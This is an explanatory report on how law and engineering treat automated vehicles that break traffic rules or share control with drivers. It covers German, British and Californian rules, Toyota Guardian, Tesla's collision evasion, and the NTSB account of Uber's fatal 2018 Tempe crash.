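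Charles Fox, who uses game theory to study how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact, made the case for edging through pedestrians. He argued that if people learn that a car will always stop for them, they will always step in front of it and it will never get anywhere, so the car needs to pose a small but credible threat. This argument does not establish that the car must be willing to injure anyone, because Fox says the threat can be anything pedestrians want to avoid. Another respondent, Apollo Vehicle Safety, suggested increasingly strident sounds or a spray of water.

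London's Metropolitan Police proposed that the car should always obey the law and leave any violation to the "user-in-charge", a person on board who is not driving but can take over. That could work in a private car with a qualified person in the driver's seat, but not in an empty robotaxi, which has no user-in-charge.

### The careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 did not turn these answers into a list of permitted violations. To be authorised as self-driving, a car must be able to travel "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it does not require perfect compliance. Ministers must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding what is acceptable.

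The Act requires principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for better road safety overall. The Urban Transport Group, which represents city transport authorities, quotes two alternatives that the Law Commissions had considered: a car as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and a car safer than the average human driver. The Act's standard is more demanding than the second, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

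The 2024 Act's safety standard is still hard to apply to a car that must break a rule to let an ambulance pass. British courts use a very similar phrase to judge single acts, since careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The Act uses it to set a general level of safety for authorised vehicles. A fleet could meet that level across millions of miles even if its cars always blocked ambulances, or always crossed the line without checking for cyclists. To settle such cases, the safety principles would have to cover particular manoeuvres. The Highway Code does not help much, because it tells drivers to let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs.

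The law is clearer about who is responsible. TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers* reported that the Law Commissions recommended moving legal responsibility for how the car drives from the human driver to the company behind the system. Under the Act, an authorised company is responsible for how the car drives, and a licensed operator has further duties on trips without a user-in-charge. If the car commits an infraction, the regulator can order changes or impose a fine. A user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for what the car does while it is driving itself.

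Under the government's timetable, most of this is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the safety principles should contain. The principles cannot take effect until ministers lay them before Parliament. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

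### California: a notice instead of a ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a driverless Waymo. They had nobody to ticket, so they had to contact the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*.

AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, created a substitute for the traffic ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The *Order to Adopt*, which contains the 2026 rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), sets out the procedure. The officer records the alleged violation, its date, time and place, the car's number plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. If the officer has stopped the car, the officer puts the notice with its registration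 papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. Otherwise the officer sends it to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.

The company must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it as a priority because the car's behaviour seemed dangerous. AB 1777 sets no fine. According to the California State Assembly (2024), it is meant to give the DMV enough data to track safety and adjust permits when necessary.

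Keeping score of violations may deter companies better than fines. Koopman told ABC7 News that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that keeping score may be enough to motivate it (*Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*). Austin's $300 tickets support his point about fines, but whether keeping score works depends on whether the DMV acts on the results. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in each car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". It used those words when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

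The same rules require a company to certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the car's occupants or other road users. The company builds its own interpretation of "necessary" into the software, and the DMV can question that interpretation afterwards.

The literal wording of the exception does not cover the broken-down lorry, because crossing the line would only save time. The company would need another provision of traffic law that permits the crossing. The exception fits the ambulance better, because the patient inside is also a road user and may be in danger. California's approach therefore suits the ambulance better than the lorry, while Germany's suits the lorry better.

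### The ambulance under each law

| | Germany | Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully working | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to cross the line | The technical supervisor, unless the duty to make way already permits it | The software, within the terms of the car's authorisation | The software, if crossing is necessary for safety |
| Who answers for it | The vehicle's keeper, and the supervisor for giving approval | The authorised company or the licensed operator | The company that holds the permit |
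| What they must record | The approval, with the car's position, speed and the commands it received | Depends on regulations and the terms of authorisation | The notice, if an officer issues one |

Germany has the strongest record-keeping requirement. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper, usually the company running the vehicle, to store data whenever a technical supervisor intervenes or the vehicle makes an unplanned lane change. The data include the delay on the radio link, so an investigator could check how current the supervisor's information was. In Britain, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022) consulted on storing driving data for three years, but the details depend on rules made under the British Act.

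California requires a recorder that preserves sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but this requirement does not apply when the taxi crosses the line without hitting anyone. The DMV can ask for camera footage after an officer issues a notice, and the company may well have kept it, but the notice has no required field for the reason for the crossing. Without the footage, a sensible crossing for an ambulance and a careless drift into a cycle lane could look the same on the form.

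### The safety argument for breaking rules

Some researchers think a complete ban on violations would make roads more dangerous. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that traffic law already relies on discretion. Phrases such as "due care" require drivers to use judgement, and the police ignore many small breaches or never see them. An automated car records every breach, so prosecutors would have to either pursue all of them or decide openly which ones to tolerate.

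They also claim that strictly obeying traffic rules will sometimes be riskier than breaking one. One of their examples is a car that briefly exceeds the speed limit to finish overtaking before it meets oncoming traffic. Suppose the limit is 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the car is passing a lorry travelling at 20 m/s, with another 30 metres to gain on the lorry before it can pull in. At the limit this takes 6 seconds, during which the car and an oncoming vehicle at 25 m/s cover a combined 300 metres. At 27 m/s it takes 4.3 seconds and they cover about 223 metres. Speeding slightly therefore reduces the clear road the car needs by roughly a quarter, ignoring the time it takes to speed up.

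Several British respondents rejected this kind of example, saying the car should not have started to overtake or should drop back. They are usually right, but the oncoming vehicle may have come out of a side road, and another car may have closed the gap behind the lorry. A ban on speeding would then remove the safest remaining option. Reed and colleagues have no crash data to show how often this happens. They drew on the British consultation and informal conversations with experts they knew, which show that people disagree but not how many injuries either policy would prevent.

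They also doubt that engineers could write down all the exceptions in advance, or that software could learn them from examples, since dangerous situations are rare and varied. They propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what the car should aim for and how much each aim matters. The car would estimate the result of each option, including the illegal ones, and choose the one with the highest score. For the ambulance, the score might count the risk to cyclists, the delay to the patient and the chance of confusing other drivers.

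The function would always apply, because defining the emergencies that should switch it on would be as hard as listing the exceptions. California's rule has the same problem, since the software must determine whether a violation is "necessary" before using the exception.

### Would companies write their own traffic law?

If software may break traffic rules when its developers think it wise, a private company is in effect deciding which laws apply to its cars. Two companies' taxis could treat the same solid line differently, and neither their customers nor the cyclists beside them would have had a say.

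Reed and colleagues share this worry and use it to support their proposal. Without a public standard, they argue, manufacturers will make these choices anyway. They therefore want legislators to set the goal function after public consultation, test its effects in simulation and revise it as evidence comes in. Companies could still make their cars sporty or comfortable within its limits. The researchers reject an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose whether to put themselves or other people first.

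This answers only part of the objection. Parliament could decide how much a minute's delay to an ambulance counts against a small risk to a cyclist, but the company's software would still estimate the delay and the risk. A company that wanted its cars to make faster progress could use optimistic estimates without changing the official weights. Regulators would need to test those estimates, and the proposal does not explain how. Unlike a rulebook, a single score also allows enough delay to outweigh a serious danger to a person.

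German law sets some public priorities without specifying a full goal function. Section 1e requires the accident-avoidance system to put human life first when harm is unavoidable, and forbids it to weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. A legislature can understand and debate rules this short. It could write similar rules for common violations, such as one letting a car enter an empty cycle lane at walking pace to make way for an ambulance. The list would never be complete, but the legislature, rather than the companies, would make the most frequent decisions.

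### One permission, thousands of cars

When a human driver misjudges whether to break a traffic rule, the mistake usually affects one street, but a software rule that allows the same exception applies in every car that has the update. If 4,000 taxis each cross a solid line once a week and one crossing in 100,000 causes a collision, the fleet will have about two such collisions a year. One person crossing just as often, with the same risk, would average one collision about every 1,900 years.

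The comparison is a little unfair, because 4,000 human drivers taking the same risk would also have two collisions a year. The fleet's particular danger is that all its cars can make the same mistake. If the software mistakes the flashing lights of a parked breakdown truck for an ambulance's, every taxi that passes the truck may move into the cycle lane, and taxis in other cities may do the same when they pass similar trucks. Waymo's cars repeatedly made errors of this kind around school buses and closed lanes.

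A prohibition is also copied to every car in a fleet. If the software may never cross the line, every taxi will block any ambulance that needs the space. The danger of copying a bad rule is therefore a reason to choose the rule carefully and find its failures quickly, whether it allows or forbids crossing.

Germany's technical supervisor is a partial safeguard, because a person may notice that the supposed ambulance is a breakdown truck. But a person can be slow or wrong, as Waymo's remote assistants were. When an ambulance approaches, it is better for the software to have a narrow permission to break the rule by itself, provided the car moves slowly and has checked the space. The regulator must also be able to withdraw that permission from the whole fleet, as California can by restricting a permit.

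A regulator can use that power in time only if it learns about bad decisions before one injures somebody. Police will see only a small share of these decisions. California could require companies to log every deliberate violation and the reason for it, and to keep the sensor data, as it already requires for the seconds before a collision.

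## Toyota Guardian and MIT's shared-control car

German law lets a remote technical supervisor approve a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule. Two proposals from the late 2010s would instead keep a person in the driver's seat. In Toyota's Guardian, the human drives and the machine corrects dangerous mistakes. In Lex Fridman's MIT prototype, either the human or the machine may drive, and the car monitors both the road and the driver to decide which of them should.

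Toyota Guardian and MIT's car both differ from Tesla's FSD, in which the machine drives and the human has to catch its mistakes. Google tried that arrangement years earlier and gave it up.

### Google's commuters

In autumn 2012 Google, whose car project later became Waymo, lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees who did not work on them. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. The volunteers drove to the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and turned on the self-driving feature. They had promised to pay attention the whole time and knew a camera was filming them.

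The volunteers found their commute less tiring, but they soon stopped watching the road. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Others napped or put on make-up, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*.

Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but the research was discouraging. In one study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. A car at 65 mph covers almost 500 metres in that time. Google decided to build cars that need no driver, partly because they could serve people who cannot drive.

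Google's trial is good evidence that a promise to pay attention is not enough to keep drivers watching the road. It is weaker evidence against driver monitoring of every kind, because Google did not publish how many volunteers stopped watching, and its account does not mention any alert for drivers who looked away. The trial is also of little use for judging Guardian, because a driver using Guardian drives the whole time.

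### How Guardian corrects a driver

At the 2019 CES technology show, Toyota compared Guardian to the controls of a fighter jet. The pilot moves the stick, and thousands of times a second a computer translates the movement into commands that keep the jet stable and inside a safety envelope, the range of movements it can make safely. A car's envelope is harder to calculate because it depends on the tyres' grip and on where everything around the car is and will go next.

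Toyota's example was a three-car crash on a Californian motorway that hurt nobody. A person was driving one of the cars, a Toyota test vehicle, with the automation off while its sensors recorded data. Engineers rebuilt the crash in simulation and then on a test track, with real vehicles and a soft dummy car. They found that Guardian's best option was to accelerate the car away from the vehicles approaching it.

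Toyota did not give distances or speeds, so the figures in this version of the crash are invented:

- **Predict the path.** The Toyota and a car in the next lane are both travelling at 27 m/s (97 km/h). The other car is drifting sideways and will reach the Toyota in 2 seconds. Its front overlaps the last 2 metres of the Toyota, so it will hit the rear corner.
- **Compare the path with the limits.** The software has used half a second to detect the danger. To get clear with a metre to spare, the Toyota has to gain 3 metres in the remaining 1.5 seconds, which takes an acceleration of 2.7 m/s². If both cars are 5 metres long, dropping back behind the other car means losing 9 metres. That takes braking of 8 m/s², close to the most that tyres can manage on a dry road.
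- **Blend in a correction.** If the driver is holding a steady speed, Guardian adds the full 2.7 m/s². If the driver is already accelerating at 2 m/s², it adds only 0.7.
- **Hand back.** Once the Toyota is clear, the correction shrinks to zero and the driver's pedals work as usual.

The Toyota reaches about 112 km/h as it escapes, which may be over the speed limit. Guardian therefore also needs a ranking of rules, with avoiding a collision above obeying the speed limit.

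The third step follows what *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) calls the minimum intervention principle. In a simple version, the software chooses the command u that satisfies:

minimise |u − u_driver|, provided that the predicted path stays inside the envelope

Here u_driver is what the driver is asking for. If the driver's own path is safe, u equals u_driver and Guardian does nothing.

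*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared blended control with an on-off switch in a driving simulator. In the blended version, the driver and the automation could turn the steering wheel at the same time. In the switched version, any push from the driver above 0.2 newton metres, a very light touch, cut the automation's steering to zero. The automation came back gradually after the driver had stayed below that threshold for more than a second.

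Switching control between the driver and the machine makes it clear who is steering, but the machine can stop steering before the driver is ready. Blending their steering avoids that gap, though the two may work against each other. Blending may also help drivers stay attentive. Teslarati's *Drivers using ‘cooperative steering’ more likely to stay engaged* reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, in which drivers were more likely to stay involved if their steering did not turn the system off.

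Some rescues last longer than a second or two. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* reports on a talk by John Leonard, an MIT professor working with the Toyota Research Institute, and Avinash Balachandran of the institute. In their example, a camera detects that the driver has fallen asleep, and Guardian guides the car to a safe stop. If the driver becomes alert, Guardian offers to hand back control. This stop is a fallback manoeuvre, so Guardian has to check the lane and the shoulder, as a driverless taxi does.

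### MIT's car decides who should drive

Fridman (2019), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, argues that driving is very difficult, that people are great at it, and that they can learn to share it with a machine. In his view, a fully driverless car needs exceptional perception and control because it has to handle the rarest 1% of situations. A shared car needs only good perception and control, but it must be exceptional at sensing and communicating with the driver.

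He bases the car on seven principles:

- **Shared autonomy:** keep the driver involved, and treat shared and full autonomy as the only two levels that matter.
- **Learning from data:** improve every part of the system with recorded driving, especially rare cases.
- **Human sensing:** monitor the driver at least as rigorously as the road.
- **Shared perception and control:** use what the car detects to inform the driver as well as to steer.
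- **Deep personalisation:** adapt the car to one particular driver.
- **Imperfect by design:** show the driver the system's limitations instead of hiding them.
- **System-level experience:** judge the safety and enjoyment of the whole car, since good parts can still work badly together.

Software estimates 30 times a second where the driver is looking, what they are doing and how much mental effort they are making. Outward-facing cameras detect the lanes, the drivable area and other road users. The car merges all of this into one estimate of risk, which guides the transfer of control. The driver can also take or give up control by voice or by turning the wheel.

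In Fridman's examples, the risk becomes high under manual control when the driver keeps glancing at a smartphone, and under machine control when a pedestrian is nearby.

The paper does not give a formula for merging the two kinds of information. One simple rule would compare how likely the driver and the machine are to miss a hazard, as in this invented example:

| Situation | Chance the driver misses a hazard | Chance the machine misses it | Who should drive |
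|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway, driver texting | 20% | 1% | The machine |
| Pedestrians near roadworks, driver watching | 2% | 10% | The driver |
| Pedestrians near roadworks, driver texting | 20% | 10% | The machine, but only to slow down |

In the last row, the difficult case, both the machine and the person drive badly. The machine is the better of the two, so it should slow the car and alert the person well before the roadworks. The driver's 20% does not fall to 2% as soon as they look up. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) measured drivers' responses in a full-scale simulator during the first seconds after a handover, when their mental state changes rapidly and the risk is higher.

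The MIT car also involves the driver through what Fridman calls "arguing machines". A second neural network, trained on human steering, runs alongside the main driving software, and the car brings in the driver when the two disagree. The driver can resolve the disagreement, which two conflicting sensors cannot do by themselves, but only if the driver has been watching.

Personalisation is the most questionable principle. The car learns from its owner's driving, so it may also learn bad habits such as following too closely. Each car would gradually come to drive differently. This might keep a whole fleet from making the same mistake, as Waymo's did at closed lanes, but testing one car would then reveal less about the others. Fridman compares the owner to a horse trainer, who is partly responsible for how the horse behaves. He wisely presents this as a way to experience the car, not as a legal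 rule, since an owner has no practical way to inspect what the network has learned.

The paper describes a working prototype but reports no trial results, such as how often the car picked the wrong driver. Veoneer, a supplier of car safety equipment, paid for the research.

### Pratt's argument that the driver can stay

Gill Pratt, who led the Toyota Research Institute when it developed Guardian, made the best-known case for this approach. He argues that saving lives does not require removing the driver. A car that can drive itself has to notice danger, predict what will happen and plan an escape, and the same sensors and software can protect a person who is driving. In IEEE Spectrum's 2018 article *Gill Pratt of Toyota*, he calls companies' usual justification for removing the driver, that it will save lives, "backwards thinking".

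In a 2017 interview with Ackerman, *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, Pratt also said that machines stay vigilant, while people are better at working out what other people intend. Each does what it is good at if the person drives and the machine watches for danger. Level 2 reverses these roles, so the human has to stay vigilant while the machine drives.

Pratt also thinks better automation can make Level 2 worse. He imagines a car that alerts its driver to take over once every 200,000 miles. Someone who replaces their car every 100,000 miles would get one alert for every two cars they own, and would probably be unprepared for it.

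Pratt's other reason is public opinion. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), he asked whether Americans would accept machines that were twice as safe as human drivers but still killed 17,500 people a year. He doubted they would, though he agreed with Ackerman that rejecting a safer machine would be irrational.

The central argument rebuts the claim that saving lives requires removing the driver, but it does not show that a human with Guardian is as safe as a good driverless car. The comparison depends on how many human errors Guardian fails to correct and how many errors the driverless car makes, and Pratt had no figures for either.

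Pratt called Guardian the "technological equivalent to Level 4", so it is not much simpler than a car that drives itself. Its advantage is that a missed hazard matters less while a person is also watching the road. A company could therefore sell Guardian before the technology was good enough to drive alone, as long as it rarely intervened by mistake. This argument was stronger in 2018, when driverless cars seemed years away, than it is now that driverless taxis carry the public.

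Pratt accepted that there was also an economic case for removing the driver, because a taxi or lorry costs less to run without one. GM later found that developing robotaxis could cost more than this would save.

### People who cannot drive

Guardian doesn't help people who are blind or too frail to drive. Toyota accepted this in a 2019 statement by Pratt, which says that Chauffeur, its separate project for driverless cars, could give them mobility. The institute had both goals from the start, according to Pratt's essay in Mechanix Illustrated's *Autonomous Driving* (2019). This limitation doesn't weaken his safety argument, but it means Guardian can't replace driverless cars.

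Toyota proposed using Guardian to check a driverless system the same way it checks a human driver. It planned to fit Guardian to its e-Palette shuttles, whichever company supplied the driving software. This is a good use of Guardian if the driving software comes from another company. It is less useful with Chauffeur, because Toyota builds Guardian and Chauffeur from the same underlying technology, so both may miss the same pedestrian.

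### Relying on the rescue

Drivers who expect the car to rescue them may take more risks. If Guardian prevented half of the crashes drivers would otherwise cause, drivers would cancel the benefit by making twice as many dangerous mistakes.

Drivers probably come to rely on this kind of help more if they notice it often. Most people would go years without needing Guardian to prevent a crash, so they would have little chance to get used to it. But if a car takes over every time the driver looks away, the driver quickly learns that looking away is safe.

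### When the correction is wrong

Carmakers already warn drivers about false interventions. The Genesis owner's manual *Before Using Driver Assistance Systems* says the systems may brake or steer when the driver does not want them to.

Such mistakes must be rare for Guardian to make driving safer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose drivers would crash once every 500,000 miles without Guardian, and it prevents half of those crashes, or one per million miles. If one in 20 false interventions causes a crash, Guardian prevents more crashes than it causes only if false interventions happen less than once every 50,000 miles. For somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year, that is about once every four years.

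The software in *CARPAL* (2020) predicts a car's path and estimates how useful each prediction is for deciding whether to intervene. In tests on risky driving situations, it detected more real dangers and raised fewer false alarms than methods that predicted the path without considering how the prediction would be used.

One wrong correction can also lead to another. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) demonstrated this in simulations of an F-16, the kind of aircraft that inspired Guardian. If the software calculates its limits from a path that its own assistance has already changed, unsafe assistance shifts the limits too, and the next unsafe command can fall within them. The solution was to calculate the limits from the path the aircraft would have taken without assistance. Guardian would need a similar safeguard so that, if it wrongly steered a car towards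 the verge, it would not treat the new course as the driver's choice.

### Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion

On 4 September 2026 Tesla announced a feature that resembles Guardian. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* reports that FSD can now switch itself on while a person is driving. Tesla calls the feature Automatic Collision Evasion. News reports describe two triggers with different limits:

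| | Collision ahead | Inattention or accidental switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A frontal collision is imminent and braking may not be enough | The driver reaches towards the back seat, for example, or seems to have turned off FSD by mistake |
| Roads | Motorways | Motorways and other roads |
| Speed | Below 85 mph (137 km/h) | About 36 to 137 km/h |

In the first case, the car can steer, brake or accelerate around the hazard. Teslarati (2026) reports that it does not do this if it detects pedestrians or cyclists, or if the road is slippery. The feature needs Tesla's newer HW4 computer, a bought or rented copy of FSD, and automatic emergency braking switched on.

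It is sensible not to swerve near pedestrians, but on most city streets this leaves ordinary braking as the only automatic response to a collision ahead. The restriction also relies on the cameras to spot people. If low sun hides a cyclist on the shoulder, the software may treat the shoulder as a clear escape route.

The second trigger is almost exactly what Google's volunteer did when he reached for his laptop. Google saw that as a reason to stop relying on drivers, while Tesla has FSD take over the driving. This protects a driver who reaches back once without thinking, but it could also teach drivers that they can reach back whenever they like because FSD will drive for them.

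According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), FSD tries to keep the car safe "and then continue driving". The car chimes to return control once the danger has passed, but until they respond, a driver who has just been inattentive is supervising a Level 2 system.

Tesla has also made the manoeuvre hard to cancel by accident. The accelerator stops working, and light braking slows the car without ending the manoeuvre, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla artık kazadan kaçmak için kontrolü devralabilecek*. The driver has to turn the wheel firmly to take over. This prevents a panicking driver from interrupting a manoeuvre that would avoid a crash, but it also makes a mistaken manoeuvre harder to stop.

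Electrek worries mainly that a mistaken swerve is more dangerous than mistaken braking. Tesla has a history of false braking, although Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla* says that NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2026, after reports had fallen to a handful. Tesla has not said how often it expects the new feature to intervene or how it handles false alarms, according to Phonandroid's *Cette nouvelle fonction des Tesla surveille les conducteurs distraits* (2026). At launch, Tesla also had not said whether owners could turn the feature off, but turning off FSD or emergency braking should disable it, since it needs both.

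The early evidence is anecdotal. In late September an owner posted a video and said that FSD had switched itself back on just as he was about to hit a kerb. The head of Tesla's AI team shared the video. One success is not enough to show how often the feature fails or steers when it should not.

Other carmakers sell narrower versions of Tesla's feature, which hands the whole driving task to FSD. Kia's *Emergency Steering (Driver steering assist)* describes a system that helps the driver steer away from a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist at about 40 to 85 km/h.

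### Racetrack research and Tesla's fleet data

Toyota does not appear to have published any measurement of how many crashes Guardian prevents. Its research institute has kept working on the idea under other names. *Human-Centric Intelligent Driving* (Balachandran, Chen, Goh and colleagues, 2022) presents the idea as a way to spread the benefits of automation sooner and to protect people who prefer to drive. In 2023 the institute showed reporters a driverless Lexus that dodged obstacles at high speed on a racetrack, according to The Robot Report. Such skills could help Guardian on black ice, where an ordinary driver would lose control.

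Some newer systems teach the driver. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which several of the institute's researchers co-wrote, presents a system that shares control of the steering wheel to teach advanced driving skills. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) tested automated coaching on people driving a simulated racetrack. Teaching is a promising way to reduce reliance on the system, because a driver who has learned to control a skid needs rescuing less often. But learning to race better may not reduce crashes in everyday driving, and skill does not help a driver who is asleep.

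The best available figures on Pratt's claim come from Tesla and concern simpler features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas, both with and without active safety features. On main urban roads, FSD's rate of major collisions was 31% of the rate for manually driven cars with the features and 10% of the rate for those without. These figures imply that manually driven cars with the features had major collisions at about a third of the rate of those without (0.10/0.31). The same calculation gives about half the rate on smaller urban and local roads.

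If the features caused even part of that difference, correcting drivers' mistakes already prevents many serious crashes, and any extra risk-taking has not cancelled the benefit. But Tesla acknowledges the figures do not account for weather, traffic or time of day. People who turn safety features off may also drive less carefully, and cars that never had the features may be older.

Tesla could measure much more reliably how Automatic Collision Evasion affects crashes. It already releases its software in stages, so it could randomly choose which eligible cars get the feature first and compare their crashes with those of the ones that don't have it yet.

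## Drivers who supervise: Uber in Tempe, a Volvo test track and Tesla's recall

Unlike Toyota's Guardian, which monitors a human driver, a Level 2 system needs the driver to monitor it. Long before carmakers gave their customers this job, psychologists doubted that people could do it well.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

Designers often automate a process because they consider its human operator unreliable. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that they then leave that operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, such as watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

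Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm must do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

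Taking over is also hard. Manual skills fade without practice, and operators need them most when something unusual has gone wrong. They must know what the process has been doing, too. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to act at once can't do that. Bainbridge added that monitoring a computer that makes better decisions than the operator is an "impossible task", because the operator can't check those decisions in real time.

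The half-hour limit does not apply directly to cars, because a driver has traffic to look at and most owners still drive by hand some of the time. But a driver has much less time to react than most plant operators. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was acceptable if the process could run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. If a failure could develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist.

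Driving experiments support her. *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki, 2020) describes a simulator study of 168 people. One group steered along a curved road in gusty wind for 30 minutes while the other supervised an automated car. Everyone then drove by hand for four minutes, knowing that an emergency was coming. The people who had been supervising crashed more often than those who had been steering, even though the steering group had done all the physical work.

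Supervising also slows drivers' reactions while the automation is still on. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later, and closer to a collision, when a Level 2 system was driving than when they drove by hand. Most acted before the hazard became urgent when driving by hand.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on Bainbridge, argues that engineers should treat people's adaptability as an asset rather than a flaw to remove. That is a good reason to keep a driver, but adaptability helps only if the driver notices the problem.

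### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had the same job as a Level 2 driver, although Uber intended the software for driverless taxis and not as a Level 2 product.

The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which used data from the car and video of the operator.

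| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Where it expected her to go | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | None yet | No prediction | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | The car is travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No change |
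| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between nowhere and along the next lane | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
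| about 1.0 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | An alert sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The car hits her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The sensors worked, and the software tracked the woman until the impact. It failed to predict her path because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A single position could not show that she was heading for the car's lane, but two positions a second apart would have, because someone crossing a road at 1.4 m/s moves 1.4 metres in that time.

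The software instead relied on assumptions about how each type of object would move. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

### The braking that Uber held back

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or an abrupt change in braking. It then held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the danger was real. It did not alert the operator during that second. Uber designed it this way because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

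After that second, the software braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. To stop in time, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s². Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because brakes take time to build up force.

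The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved her, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the self-driving software was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

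Uber's design therefore relied on a human in the last second or so, when a human could do least.

### The operator and her employer

The operator's phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had apparently put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit the woman on its next lap. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

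The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

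The crash only partly tests Bainbridge's argument. She was concerned with people who try to pay attention but lose focus, and somebody streaming a programme is hardly trying. But few people would watch television while steering by hand at 45 mph, so the automation probably made watching more tempting.

About five months before the crash, Uber also stopped putting a second employee in each car. This let it run more cars, but the remaining operator had to record events as well as watch the road. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Even so, in the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Uber knew that some operators were not watching the road, but it had no safety department or formal safety plan to deal with the problem.

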